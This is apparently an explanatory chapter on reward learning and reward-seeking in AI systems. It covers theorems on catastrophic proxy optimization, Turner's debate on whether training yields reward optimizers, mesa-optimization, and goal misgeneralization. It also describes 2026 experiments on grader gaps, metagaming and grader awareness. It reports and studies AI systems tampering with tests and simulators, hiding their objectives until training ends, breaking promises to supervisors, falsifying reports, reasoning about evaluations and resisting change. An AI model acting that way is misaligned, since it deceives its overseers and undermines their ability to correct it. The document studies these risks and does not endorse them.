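Marklund and colleagues use two baselines to define when the result is catastrophic. The *contemporary value* V₀ is the best expected performance of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* V̄ is the best expected performance of an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximizes a reward function with no information about what the designer wants. A superintelligent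 robot that maximized the output of an untrained reward model might make the world uninhabitable. They set a safety threshold V† between the two values and call performance below it catastrophic.

Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward counts power outages and checks whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. This could cause a huge blackout. Designers could rule out this failure once they had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible failures to list.

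Their main theorem concerns how much information a safe proxy must contain. The mutual information I(r*; r̂) measures, in bits, how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. If the agent's performance reaches the safety threshold, then under the theorem's assumptions

$$I(r^{*}; \hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger}) \,\|\, \mathrm{Bern}(\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2)\big)$$

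Bern(q) is a coin that lands heads with probability q, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the performance behind V̄. The *attainability* of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. The theorem uses p, the highest attainability of any outcome.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the world is in one of 1/p equally likely situations, and each outcome is attainable in only one of them. The designer must fix the proxy before learning which situation is real, so the proxy needs to rank a good outcome first in every situation. The KL term is roughly the number of bits needed to do this for one situation. Because the rewards of different outcomes are independent, information about one situation doesn't help with the others, so the total is the KL term multiplied by 1/p.

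As an illustration, if V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, a safe proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. One comparison between two options conveys at most 1 bit, so the 300,000 comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset would fall short by a factor of more than 13,000. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger hypothetical numbers for the coding agent, where describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

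### Limited capability

The same paper shows that an imperfect proxy can be useful if the agent is less capable. Let P₀ choose at random among the best uninformed policies, and let the agent choose a distribution P over policies that maximizes

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{P}[\hat{r}] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

This has the same form as the RLHF objective, with λ in place of 1/β. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any positive number of bits, some proxy within that limit and some λ give better performance than V₀. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out to be better than others in the real environment.

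They call this result Goldilocks' Law. Together with the first theorem, it describes a rise and fall like the one Gao and colleagues measured, except that the fall can end in catastrophe. Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that a suitable proxy and λ exist. It gives no method for finding them, and the improvement might be tiny.

### How far the theorem covers learned rewards

Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, and they give RLHF as an example. Several of their assumptions fit learned rewards poorly.

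The agent in the theorem knows the environment completely and finds the exact maximum over all policies. Real systems fall short of this, and the theorem doesn't establish how capable a system can become before the danger starts. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a system deployed with frozen weights isn't explicitly optimizing its objective. Whether it behaves as if it were depends on what training produces.

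The theorem also assumes that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what it reveals about the true reward. But reward models start as language models, which have learned from text both what people want and how the world works. Developers also collect comparisons of things the policy has done. In the simple case above, a designer who knew the real situation would need only about 4 bits instead of 4 billion. Marklund and colleagues recommend updating the reward as the agent acts, for much the same reason. So the theorem is a better argument against fixing an objective in advance than against learning one.

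Independence between outcomes is the least realistic assumption, because a reward model is useful only if it generalizes from some cases to others. A second version of the theorem assumes the proxy generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and replaces p with the attainability of the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same situations. But some groups are easy to reach even though each specific outcome in them is unlikely. If "the grid runs much as it does today" counted as one group, and the agent could achieve it in half of the possible environments, the minimum would fall from 4 billion bits to at most 8.

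A chat reward model doesn't fit the definition of a consequentialist objective, because it scores the text the policy writes. The answer could count as the outcome, but the policy can produce any answer to any prompt, so p is 1 and the required information is only roughly the amount needed to identify one good answer. The theorem is more relevant to agents that developers train on the results of long tasks, where the policy can't simply choose the outcome.

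### Measuring how bad an outcome is

The primordial value depends on what a very capable agent with an unrelated goal would do, which isn't obvious. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, calls a baseline of this kind problematic for this reason and proposes two others.

Their *baseline value* V^∅ is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* V^⊥ is the value of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with human preferences. To make this precise, they use the probability distribution over such sequences that has the shortest computer program. Performance V is then *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

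$$V \;\le\; \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\varnothing}$$

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a 48-by-48 grid with one good location and one bad one. Human activity has already moved the state towards the good location and, if nobody deploys an agent, keeps moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the present state and 3.7 from expected improvements. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that lowers the value to 3.9 undoes half of these benefits, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that breaks a vase might lower it to 7.7, which is only about 0.01-catastrophic.

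The orthogonal value is usually much better than the worst possible outcome. Suppose a designer wants a beautiful city in the block-building computer game Minecraft and has a phobia of spiders. Filling the world with random blocks would destroy the city, but it almost certainly wouldn't create giant spider-shaped buildings. Marklund and colleagues consider this outcome closer to the usual worry about misaligned AI, that a system will destroy what people value while pursuing something else.

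The new definition lets us compare failures under different types of objective. If a chatbot gives the shop owner useless advice and the owner ignores it, the shop stays near its baseline value. An agent that raises revenue with hidden subscriptions could push the shop's value well below the baseline if customers leave or regulators close the shop, even though the agent's reward was higher.

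## Does training on reward produce a maximizer of reward?

Marklund and colleagues' theorems are about an agent that finds the policy with the highest proxy reward and follows it. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network until its actions score well, but the trained network may or may not choose its actions to get a high score. Many writers on AI risk assumed that it would. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, challenged that assumption in 2022.

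### Turner's argument

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defined a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward to doing the task when it can't do both. For example, a robot might learn to put trash in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. If the robot is a reward optimizer, it will press the button itself when it gets the chance and leave the trash on the floor.

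Turner's first premise concerns the role of reward, which in a policy-gradient method scales a change to the weights that makes the action just taken more or less likely in similar situations. When the trash lands in the bin, the update strengthens whatever produced the movement, perhaps one part of the network that recognizes trash and another that controls the arm. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. That isn't true in general, and in November 2022 he corrected it to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The correction doesn't affect his argument, because in both versions reward acts on the network from outside.

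The second premise is that a network can do well without representing reward. Training can strengthen an interest in reward only if the robot already chooses some actions because it predicts they will bring reward. Turner asked why anyone should expect the robot to do this early in training. If the robot works in a blue room, it also sees a blue wall after every success, but nobody expects it to end up seeking blue walls.

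If both premises hold, it is not true by definition that a trained policy maximizes reward, and the reward function is not the policy's utility function. An agent uses a utility function to rank outcomes when it chooses, while a reward function determines how training changes the weights. Turner also predicted that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward above everything else. The premises don't establish this stronger claim, because a network that doesn't need a representation of reward might still learn one and act on it.

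Turner also supported the prediction with an argument that resembles Omohundro's about goal preservation. A robot that already cares about getting trash into bins can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and that less trash would then reach the bins, so it leaves the button alone. The argument applies only to a robot with a goal and some foresight. For earlier stages of training, Turner advised keeping the button out of reach. He did expect agents to develop some weaker interest in reward.

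Some textbook theorems prove that certain algorithms converge to the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner thought these theorems had no bearing on real agents. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of values for every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to those that lead to it. Suppose each step of delay multiplies value by 0.9, and a drug worth 1,000 is 20 steps away. At the starting state the drug is worth 1,000 × 0.9²⁰, or about 122, while staying put for a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10, so the agent sets off for the drug. But the theorem requires the algorithm to cover every state and action, and Turner pointed out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

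In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and the simpler REINFORCE, which don't plan with a model of the environment. The essay still covers the standard algorithms for RLHF, but not AIXI, an idealized agent designed to search for reward that appears in Ring and Orseau's work.

### The case that trained agents keep seeking reward

Turner argued about this in person with Yoshua Bengio, who had given a talk on the subject. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), with Bengio as lead author, presents the opposing view that after training, an agent "continues trying to act so as to maximize the rewards it anticipates", even if no more rewards come.

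The paper compares such an agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but, once grown, can take the fish from the trainer's hand. Similarly, every success in an AI's training coincided with a high number in some memory location. An AI that understands its own computer could conclude that it only ever needs to write that number there, and the paper calls this the uniquely correct way to generalize.

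But every success also coincided with a finished task, so the training data fit both conclusions equally well. The paper considers an agent that is already "reward-motivated", and its reasoning is sound for that agent, but the dispute is about whether training produces such an agent. The bear example is persuasive partly because bears want fish before anyone trains them.

### Planners, samplers and developers

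Some systems do search for reward, or for an estimate of it. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, looks ahead through possible moves and uses a network to estimate how likely each position is to lead to a win. Critics of Turner argue that the program's target is clearly winning, because with enough search it reaches the ends of games, where only the result counts and the network's errors no longer matter. Turner has replied that most of the program's strength in practice comes from the network's estimates, which may favour something that was only correlated with winning in training. Both descriptions can be right, depending on how much the program searches.

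An AI acting in the world can rarely search far enough ahead to reach the true result, so it has to judge outcomes using learned estimates. Such an agent is close to the cauldron robot, with a learned function in place of the hand-written one, and Turner's argument offers little reassurance about it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the agent plans with a biased reward model, a better model of the environment can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

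Restricting the claim to model-free training also helps less than it seems to, because a model-free method can produce a policy that tracks reward while it runs. For example, suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time, another pays out 20% of the time, and they occasionally swap places. If the better machine starts on the left, a network without memory learns to play the left machine and keeps playing it after a swap, until further training changes its weights. A network that receives its recent payouts as input can learn to switch. If there is a 1% chance that the machines have just swapped, three losses in a row raise the probability of a swap to 39%, and a fourth raises it to 72%. A network that has learned to use this evidence will change machines after about four losses, even with its weights frozen. So the training method alone isn't enough to tell what kind of policy it will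 produce. The network still isn't clearly a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because winning payouts is the whole task, so the example can't distinguish pursuing reward from doing the task.

Best-of-n sampling does maximize the score over the answers it draws. Suppose the answers are programs, and one in 10,000 overwrites its own score when the grader runs it. Drawing 64 answers instead of one raises the chance of returning a tampering program from 0.01% to 0.6%, because the sampler will choose such a program whenever it draws one. The policy that wrote the programs hasn't changed and needn't represent the score, so Turner's conclusion about policies stands. But users get the output of the whole system, which selects the highest-scoring answer even when that answer got its score by tampering.

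Developers also select for reward when they try many training methods and keep the ones whose policies score well, including on tasks the policy hasn't seen. One objection is that this selection favors policies that care about reward. Turner answered the general form of this objection by pointing to evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly care about other things. He added that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it, such as reaching the goal in a maze.

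This reply works best for narrow training. If a policy has to both solve mazes and write sonnets, reaching exits is rewarded only in the first task and rhyming well only in the second, but pleasing the grader is rewarded in both. Turner anticipated this objection in 2022 and argued that broad training selects just as strongly for policies that simply do each task. That is true as long as the grader is right, but whenever it rewards an answer that departs from the task, the update favours a policy that follows the grader over one that follows the instructions. This pressure may exist in practice, since *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that a model's tendency to side with its grader trended upward during reinforcement learning.

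### Turner's reassessment

Turner was moved most by an objection about language models. In 2022 he had thought that an agent's interest in reward would come too late to dominate, because training would already have given the agent other goals by the time it learned that reward existed. People similarly come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. He noted then that he hadn't analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model, and in December 2025 he withdrew the argument for such models. They learn about reward during pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins, so some of their early choices may already depend on which actions they predict will earn reward, and training can strengthen that tendency.

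He gave two other reasons for considering reward optimizers more likely than he had in 2022. Language models may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward, and may act it out. He had also come to think that developers who wanted a model to prioritize reward could easily make it do so, perhaps just by telling it to.

Turner still holds the rest of his view, including that reward is not the target by definition and that reward functions in realistic training don't represent goals. He also doesn't count most reported reward hacking as evidence against him. A model that writes the expected test results into its code has found an unintended solution, which is specification gaming, and it can do this without seeking reward. In support, he cited an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models edited their own reward code in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. The result fits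 his view, though a model that sought reward and predicted that tampering would be detected would also rarely tamper.

The line between gaming and tampering is not always clear. Suppose a user asks a model to make a function run faster, and the model overwrites the timer so that it always reads zero. This is tampering in Everitt and Hutter's scheme because the model changed an input to its score, but it may only have been trying to produce the low number the user asked for. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle such cases. Turner pointed out that a model that writes about getting a higher reward might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs talk in its training text, or treating reward as a means to something else.

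He therefore made a falsifiable prediction that standard reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a published result would have to show a system choosing to get reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. It would have to choose this more than 70% of the time, in varied tasks, without having been instructed or trained to maximize reward. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. This bar is high, because a model that abandoned the task for reward half the time would not meet it, even though few people would want to use such a model.

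### Learned optimizers

Turner's essay built on a distinction that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues drew in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) between what a system has been optimized to do and what it optimizes for, if anything. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A designer searched for a bottle cap shape that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap is not an optimizer because it does no searching itself.

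Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible weights. It might also produce a network that is an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a *mesa-optimizer*, with an objective of its own that nobody wrote down. They expected this to be more likely when training covers many different situations, and gave a toy model of why:

$$x^{*} \;=\; \arg\max_{x}\; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

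P is the total search effort of training, measured in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. N is the number of situations that each need different behaviour. The network does x bits of search on the spot, and training uses f(x) bits to build a network that can do this. Training uses the remaining P − f(x) bits to prepare responses in advance, and these bits have to cover all N situations.

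Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, and preparation supplies almost 998 bits for each situation. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, and preparation supplies only 75 bits for each. The network's own search therefore rises from 0.5% of the total to 40%. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that the model makes questionable assumptions, and they didn't think the systems of 2019 contained dangerous learned optimizers.

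Even if training does produce an optimizer, its objective may not be the reward. In one example, a network is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. A network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things behave identically in these mazes, so they earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the first would go to a door and the second to a red object.

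### The coin experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a mismatch of this kind in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it in random places, the policy still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

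In *goal misgeneralization*, a policy keeps its abilities outside its training conditions but appears to pursue something other than the reward. *CoinRun* (2023) measured this in the game of the same name by moving the coin from its training position. A policy trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and this small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

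This failure differs from overoptimization because the reward was correct and the policy scored badly on it. A reward model that captured human wishes perfectly wouldn't have prevented it.

PPO, the algorithm that trained the policy, also trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the policy ran straight through all 114 times it got there. The policy was therefore pursuing neither the reward nor the critic's estimate of it.

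Goal misgeneralization became much rarer when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that a policy trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. But it is hard for developers to know in advance which feature to vary.

The experiment is good evidence for Turner's point that a policy trained on a reward need not pursue it. It is weaker evidence about language models, which, unlike a game-playing network, may have a concept of reward. It is also not evidence of a learned optimizer, as Langosco and colleagues stress, because a habit of moving right would explain everything the policy did.

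### What a claim about goals has to predict

Somebody could insist that the CoinRun policy maximizes a utility function after all, one that rewards moving right. The trouble is that this works for any behaviour. For a policy that always takes the same action *a* after the same history *h*, define

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

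The policy maximizes U perfectly, even if all it does is twitch. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this observation against the argument that an advanced AI must behave like a dangerous utility maximizer because it avoids wasteful choices. Yudkowsky's example of taxi rides around the Bay Area shows that certain preferences between outcomes are wasteful, but it doesn't show that a system has preferences between outcomes at all. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) replies that the pressure to avoid waste still pushes systems towards pursuing goals. This is a claim about tendencies, and it doesn't follow from the mathematics alone.

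Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* proposes making such claims meaningful by requiring that a goal predict what the system does in new situations. He compares two programs that play perfect tic-tac-toe. One works out the best move from the rules, while the other looks up each position in a table. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. Then the first program still plays perfectly but the second loses to almost anyone, so the goal of winning predicts only the first program's behaviour.

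Langosco and colleagues turned a similar idea into a calculation. They compared the probability of a policy's path if the policy were heading for some square on a grid with the path's probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies. They found a 0.9999 probability that a policy was goal-directed when it reliably went to its goal's old location, and a 0.07 probability for one that had memorized a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The test works because the list of possible goals is short, and they admit that it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

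By this standard, "the policy maximizes reward" has content if it predicts that the policy will follow the reward when the reward and the task require different actions. Turner's 70% criterion meets this standard, but a high training score doesn't, because a policy that pursues the task would have scored well too.

### What each classical worry needs

The classical agent maximized its objective, so writers had no reason to ask which of its dangers depended on maximization. For trained policies, some of these dangers depend on the policy maximizing reward, but most do not.

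| Worry | What it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart effects | Selection on an imperfect score | Training or sampling favours whatever the score overrates, even if the policy has no representation of the score. |
| Edge instantiation | Strong search | An extreme option does harm only if something finds it. The search can happen in training, in sampling or inside the policy. |
| Tampering for its own sake | A policy that cares about the score | Otherwise a higher score gives the policy no reason to abandon the task. |
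| Resistance to change | Goals that extend beyond the change | A change costs an agent nothing if everything it cares about is over by then. |

Gans's example with three answers illustrates the first row. Its policy is a list of three probabilities, which can't have goals, but the policy's quality still falls when the penalty is weak.

Strong search can lead to extreme actions when the objective is wrong. Hubinger and colleagues warned that a learned optimizer might take such actions, which its developers never intended, to maximize its own objective. Inspecting the reward model's highest-scoring outputs wouldn't reveal these actions, because the network isn't maximizing the reward model's score.

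A policy can tamper with its reward even when a high score isn't its goal. It can pick up tampering as a habit after an accident in training, or tamper as a means to something else. In a footnote to Turner's essay, the researcher Quintin Pope remarks that the trash robot might well take control of the reward button to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values. From outside, this would look much like seeking reward for its own sake.

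Pope's robot needs a long-term goal, and so does any agent that resists being changed. Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a small grid, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B. The agent will run five times, and developers can change its weights only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, the developers' update makes it prefer A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A on the first two runs and B on the rest, it reaches B three times. An agent that cares about all five runs and knows how training works will therefore hide its objective until training ends, while one that cares only about the current run will go to B and be corrected.

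The same condition applies to an agent that does want reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an AI that disempowers people so that nobody can ever stop it from receiving maximal reward. This agent has to care about its reward at all future times. If it cared only about the score of its present answer, it might cheat on that answer, but it would gain nothing from staying switched on afterwards.

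## Experiments on what trained models pursue

A model that pursues reward from its grader behaves just like one that pursues success at the task, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, experimenters have to make the two goals conflict. Researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, did this in 2026 by changing what models believed about their graders. They consider a model more reward-seeking the more its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

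### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

Putting a claim about the grader in the prompt is the simplest way to test what a model pursues, but Højmark and colleagues found that models can recognize this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users over the grader because graders would reward that.

The researchers instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented news articles, textbooks and company memos, written as though the claim were true. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, because if they did, a model could imitate the response.

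Most of the claims concerned three harmless choices of coding style: whether to build a Python list with a compact expression (a list comprehension) or an explicit loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to handle errors or let the program stop.

Giving a model one false belief, such as that its grader likes comprehensions, was not enough to show what it was pursuing, because the model might infer that users like them too and write them for the users' sake. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions.

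The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority: users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while another copy learns the reverse. The *grader gap*, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues define it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), is the difference in behaviour between the copies:

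$$\text{grader gap} \;=\; \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) \;-\; \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here *f* is a feature such as comprehensions, G is the grader and D is the opposing authority. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points. A negative gap means that the model follows D rather than G.

The researchers used log-odds when averaging over several features, because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% can't get much closer. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as a rise from 90% to 96%.

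### Testing the measurement

To check that the gap reflects what a model pursues, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it was trained to please. On three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

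They also measured two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Redwood had used reinforcement learning on coding problems to produce models that cheat by editing the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap rose from 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. This matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster and more openly than Kimi K2.5 did.

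The invented documents never mention test files, so the increase suggests that these models had learned a broader interest in what graders want, as well as a particular way to cheat.

### Reward-seeking during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning that gave OpenAI's o3 its reasoning abilities. None had received safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of disagreement.

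Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps changed much less when the documents set users, leadership and EU law against each other. Later checkpoints had therefore become more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to authorities in general. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on more realistic programming exercises.

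The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a supervisor's permission to use a file-editing tool, but gets it only by promising never to use the tool. The model can finish the task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks and leaders who want honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want tasks finished.

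| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Its behaviour changed only with documents that described both a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished. It then became honest, against its developers' supposed wishes. In the opposite condition, its reasoning in one transcript included: "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement." The researchers chose that example for its clarity, but the percentages come from about 300 runs in each condition.

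A second task, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences, gave a similar result. The difference was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

The growth might have had another cause, such as later checkpoints being better at absorbing or recalling the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations and found none adequate. However, they measured only one training run, mostly on short tasks, and fine-tuning may have changed the models in ways they didn't check. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because the documents may have failed to affect behaviour.

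These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a policy more sensitive to what it predicts the grader will reward. They don't show a reward optimizer by Turner's standard, because a model that breaks its promise is still doing the task and doesn't try to control the reward signal.

### Reasoning about graders and oversight

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI in March 2026, studied the same training run by reading the model's written reasoning. They looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside a scenario's story. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by acting on knowledge from outside the game.

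Metagaming differs from reward-seeking because a model can think about a grader and then ignore it, or act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

Although o3's training included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased on tests of engineering ability. The increase also occurred in a task where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it.

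The increase in writing about evaluation depended on the model's incentives. In one test, the model learned that scoring too high would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. It wrote more and more about evaluation as training went on. This increase did not appear in a version where scoring too low would block deployment.

More metagaming didn't reliably mean worse behaviour. In a test where the model could hide power-seeking answers from a safety board, it reasoned increasingly about oversight and reward, but its rate of misaligned actions started high and showed no significant net change.

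Safety training had mixed effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming in the task about falsifying reports fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the test where a high score would block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

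It was much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent Codex and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reduces the conflict to one choice. For example, the user asks for an even number, but a stray field in the prompt offers a reward for an odd one. The late o3 checkpoint followed the field more often than the early checkpoint or the released model did. It also followed fields named "score" or "grade", but not ones named "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just following any stray text.

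The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even after the researchers wrote that doing so would be misaligned and that they didn't want it. They also wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, and the model decoded it by reasoning alone. When they warned that a person would review any violation, the model sometimes concluded they were bluffing.

Because the hints are in the prompt, a model might treat them as a trick or mistake them for instructions. These experiments therefore isolate the model's motive less well than those using invented documents, though both suggest more reward-seeking in the late checkpoint.

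### Grader awareness in Claude models

Anthropic has looked for similar signs in the internal activity of its Claude models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a tool that translates a model's activations into short phrases. These phrases can include made-up content, so the researchers compared them with a simpler measure of the same activations.

The researchers distinguished *nominal* grader awareness, in which the model represents only that a grader exists, from *exploitative* awareness, in which it considers how the grader will interpret its actions. Both were more common in coding environments where Anthropic thought the grader could be exploited, and both increased there during training. Most of the awareness was nominal, and the model almost never wrote it down.

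To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being graded while it worked. The model then flagged fewer minor decisions as judgement calls, drew less attention to its own good conduct and said less often that it had followed instructions. Its reward fell, but the content of its solutions changed little, so grader awareness seems to have mainly produced a style that graders liked.

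The model showed less grader awareness in internal use than in training. But when the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the stylistic habits became less common even though grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the training prompts must also encourage those habits. Anthropic made all these measurements on a different version of the model from the one it released.

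Not every model shows this rise during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often the model's written output referred to a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned. This happened in most long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate then stayed roughly constant. The model therefore had a habit of referring to graders before the reinforcement learning that Anthropic measured. In alignment training environments, the rate was around 5% at the end.

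An expectation of being graded is weaker evidence of a model's motives than a grader gap, because students who know an essay will be marked may still write it for its own sake. The experiment that weakened the representation comes closer to testing motive, but the effect was mainly on presentation.

### Several motives that earn the same reward

A model might side with its grader because it values approval for its own sake, or because it wants approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining that would change another goal. A grader gap doesn't show which motive a model has. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking because both can lead to the same response to the documents.

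Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, argues that even a model that wants approval for its own sake might have any of several goals. Training reinforces some patterns of behaviour, and developers choose which models to deploy. A *fitness-seeker* wants to come out ahead in this selection, or wants something that leads closely to it. Mallen describes three main kinds:

- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward.
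- A *return-on-the-action seeker* wants each action to earn as much as possible for itself.
- A *deployment-influence seeker* wants to be the model that does the work after training, even if it has to give up reward.

The return on an action at time *t* is its own reward plus those that follow, discounted by γ:

$$G_t \;=\; r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Language model developers often give a single reward at the end of an episode. If they don't discount it, every action's return equals the episode's reward. A model that pursues return will then behave like one that pursues the episode's reward, so training can't favor either.

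A model that pursues the highest total reward for an episode and one that pursues only the best return on each action can behave differently under MONA, which gives an early action no credit for later results. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming task, the first might still write trivial tests to make its code look good. The second has no reason to, because the test-writing step earns no reward for trivial tests.

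The usual argument for expecting reward-seekers is that reward is a simple goal that works in every training task. A *schemer*, which seeks reward only to gain long-term power, needs an extra step of reasoning to get from wanting power to seeking reward. That step might disappear if training never makes use of it. Mallen points out that this argument supports the other fitness-seekers just as well, so it gives no special reason to expect a model that wants reward on the episode.

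Details of training can even favour the alternatives. PPO limits the size of each update, so beyond some point a higher return brings no more reinforcement. A model that takes risks for very high returns could lose out to one that aims directly at influence over its future behaviour.

Mallen doesn't think fitness-seekers are certain to arise, and expects real models to have mixed motives. Training might instead produce a collection of narrower habits that together score well. Mallen identifies motives that training could favour but doesn't measure how common they are.

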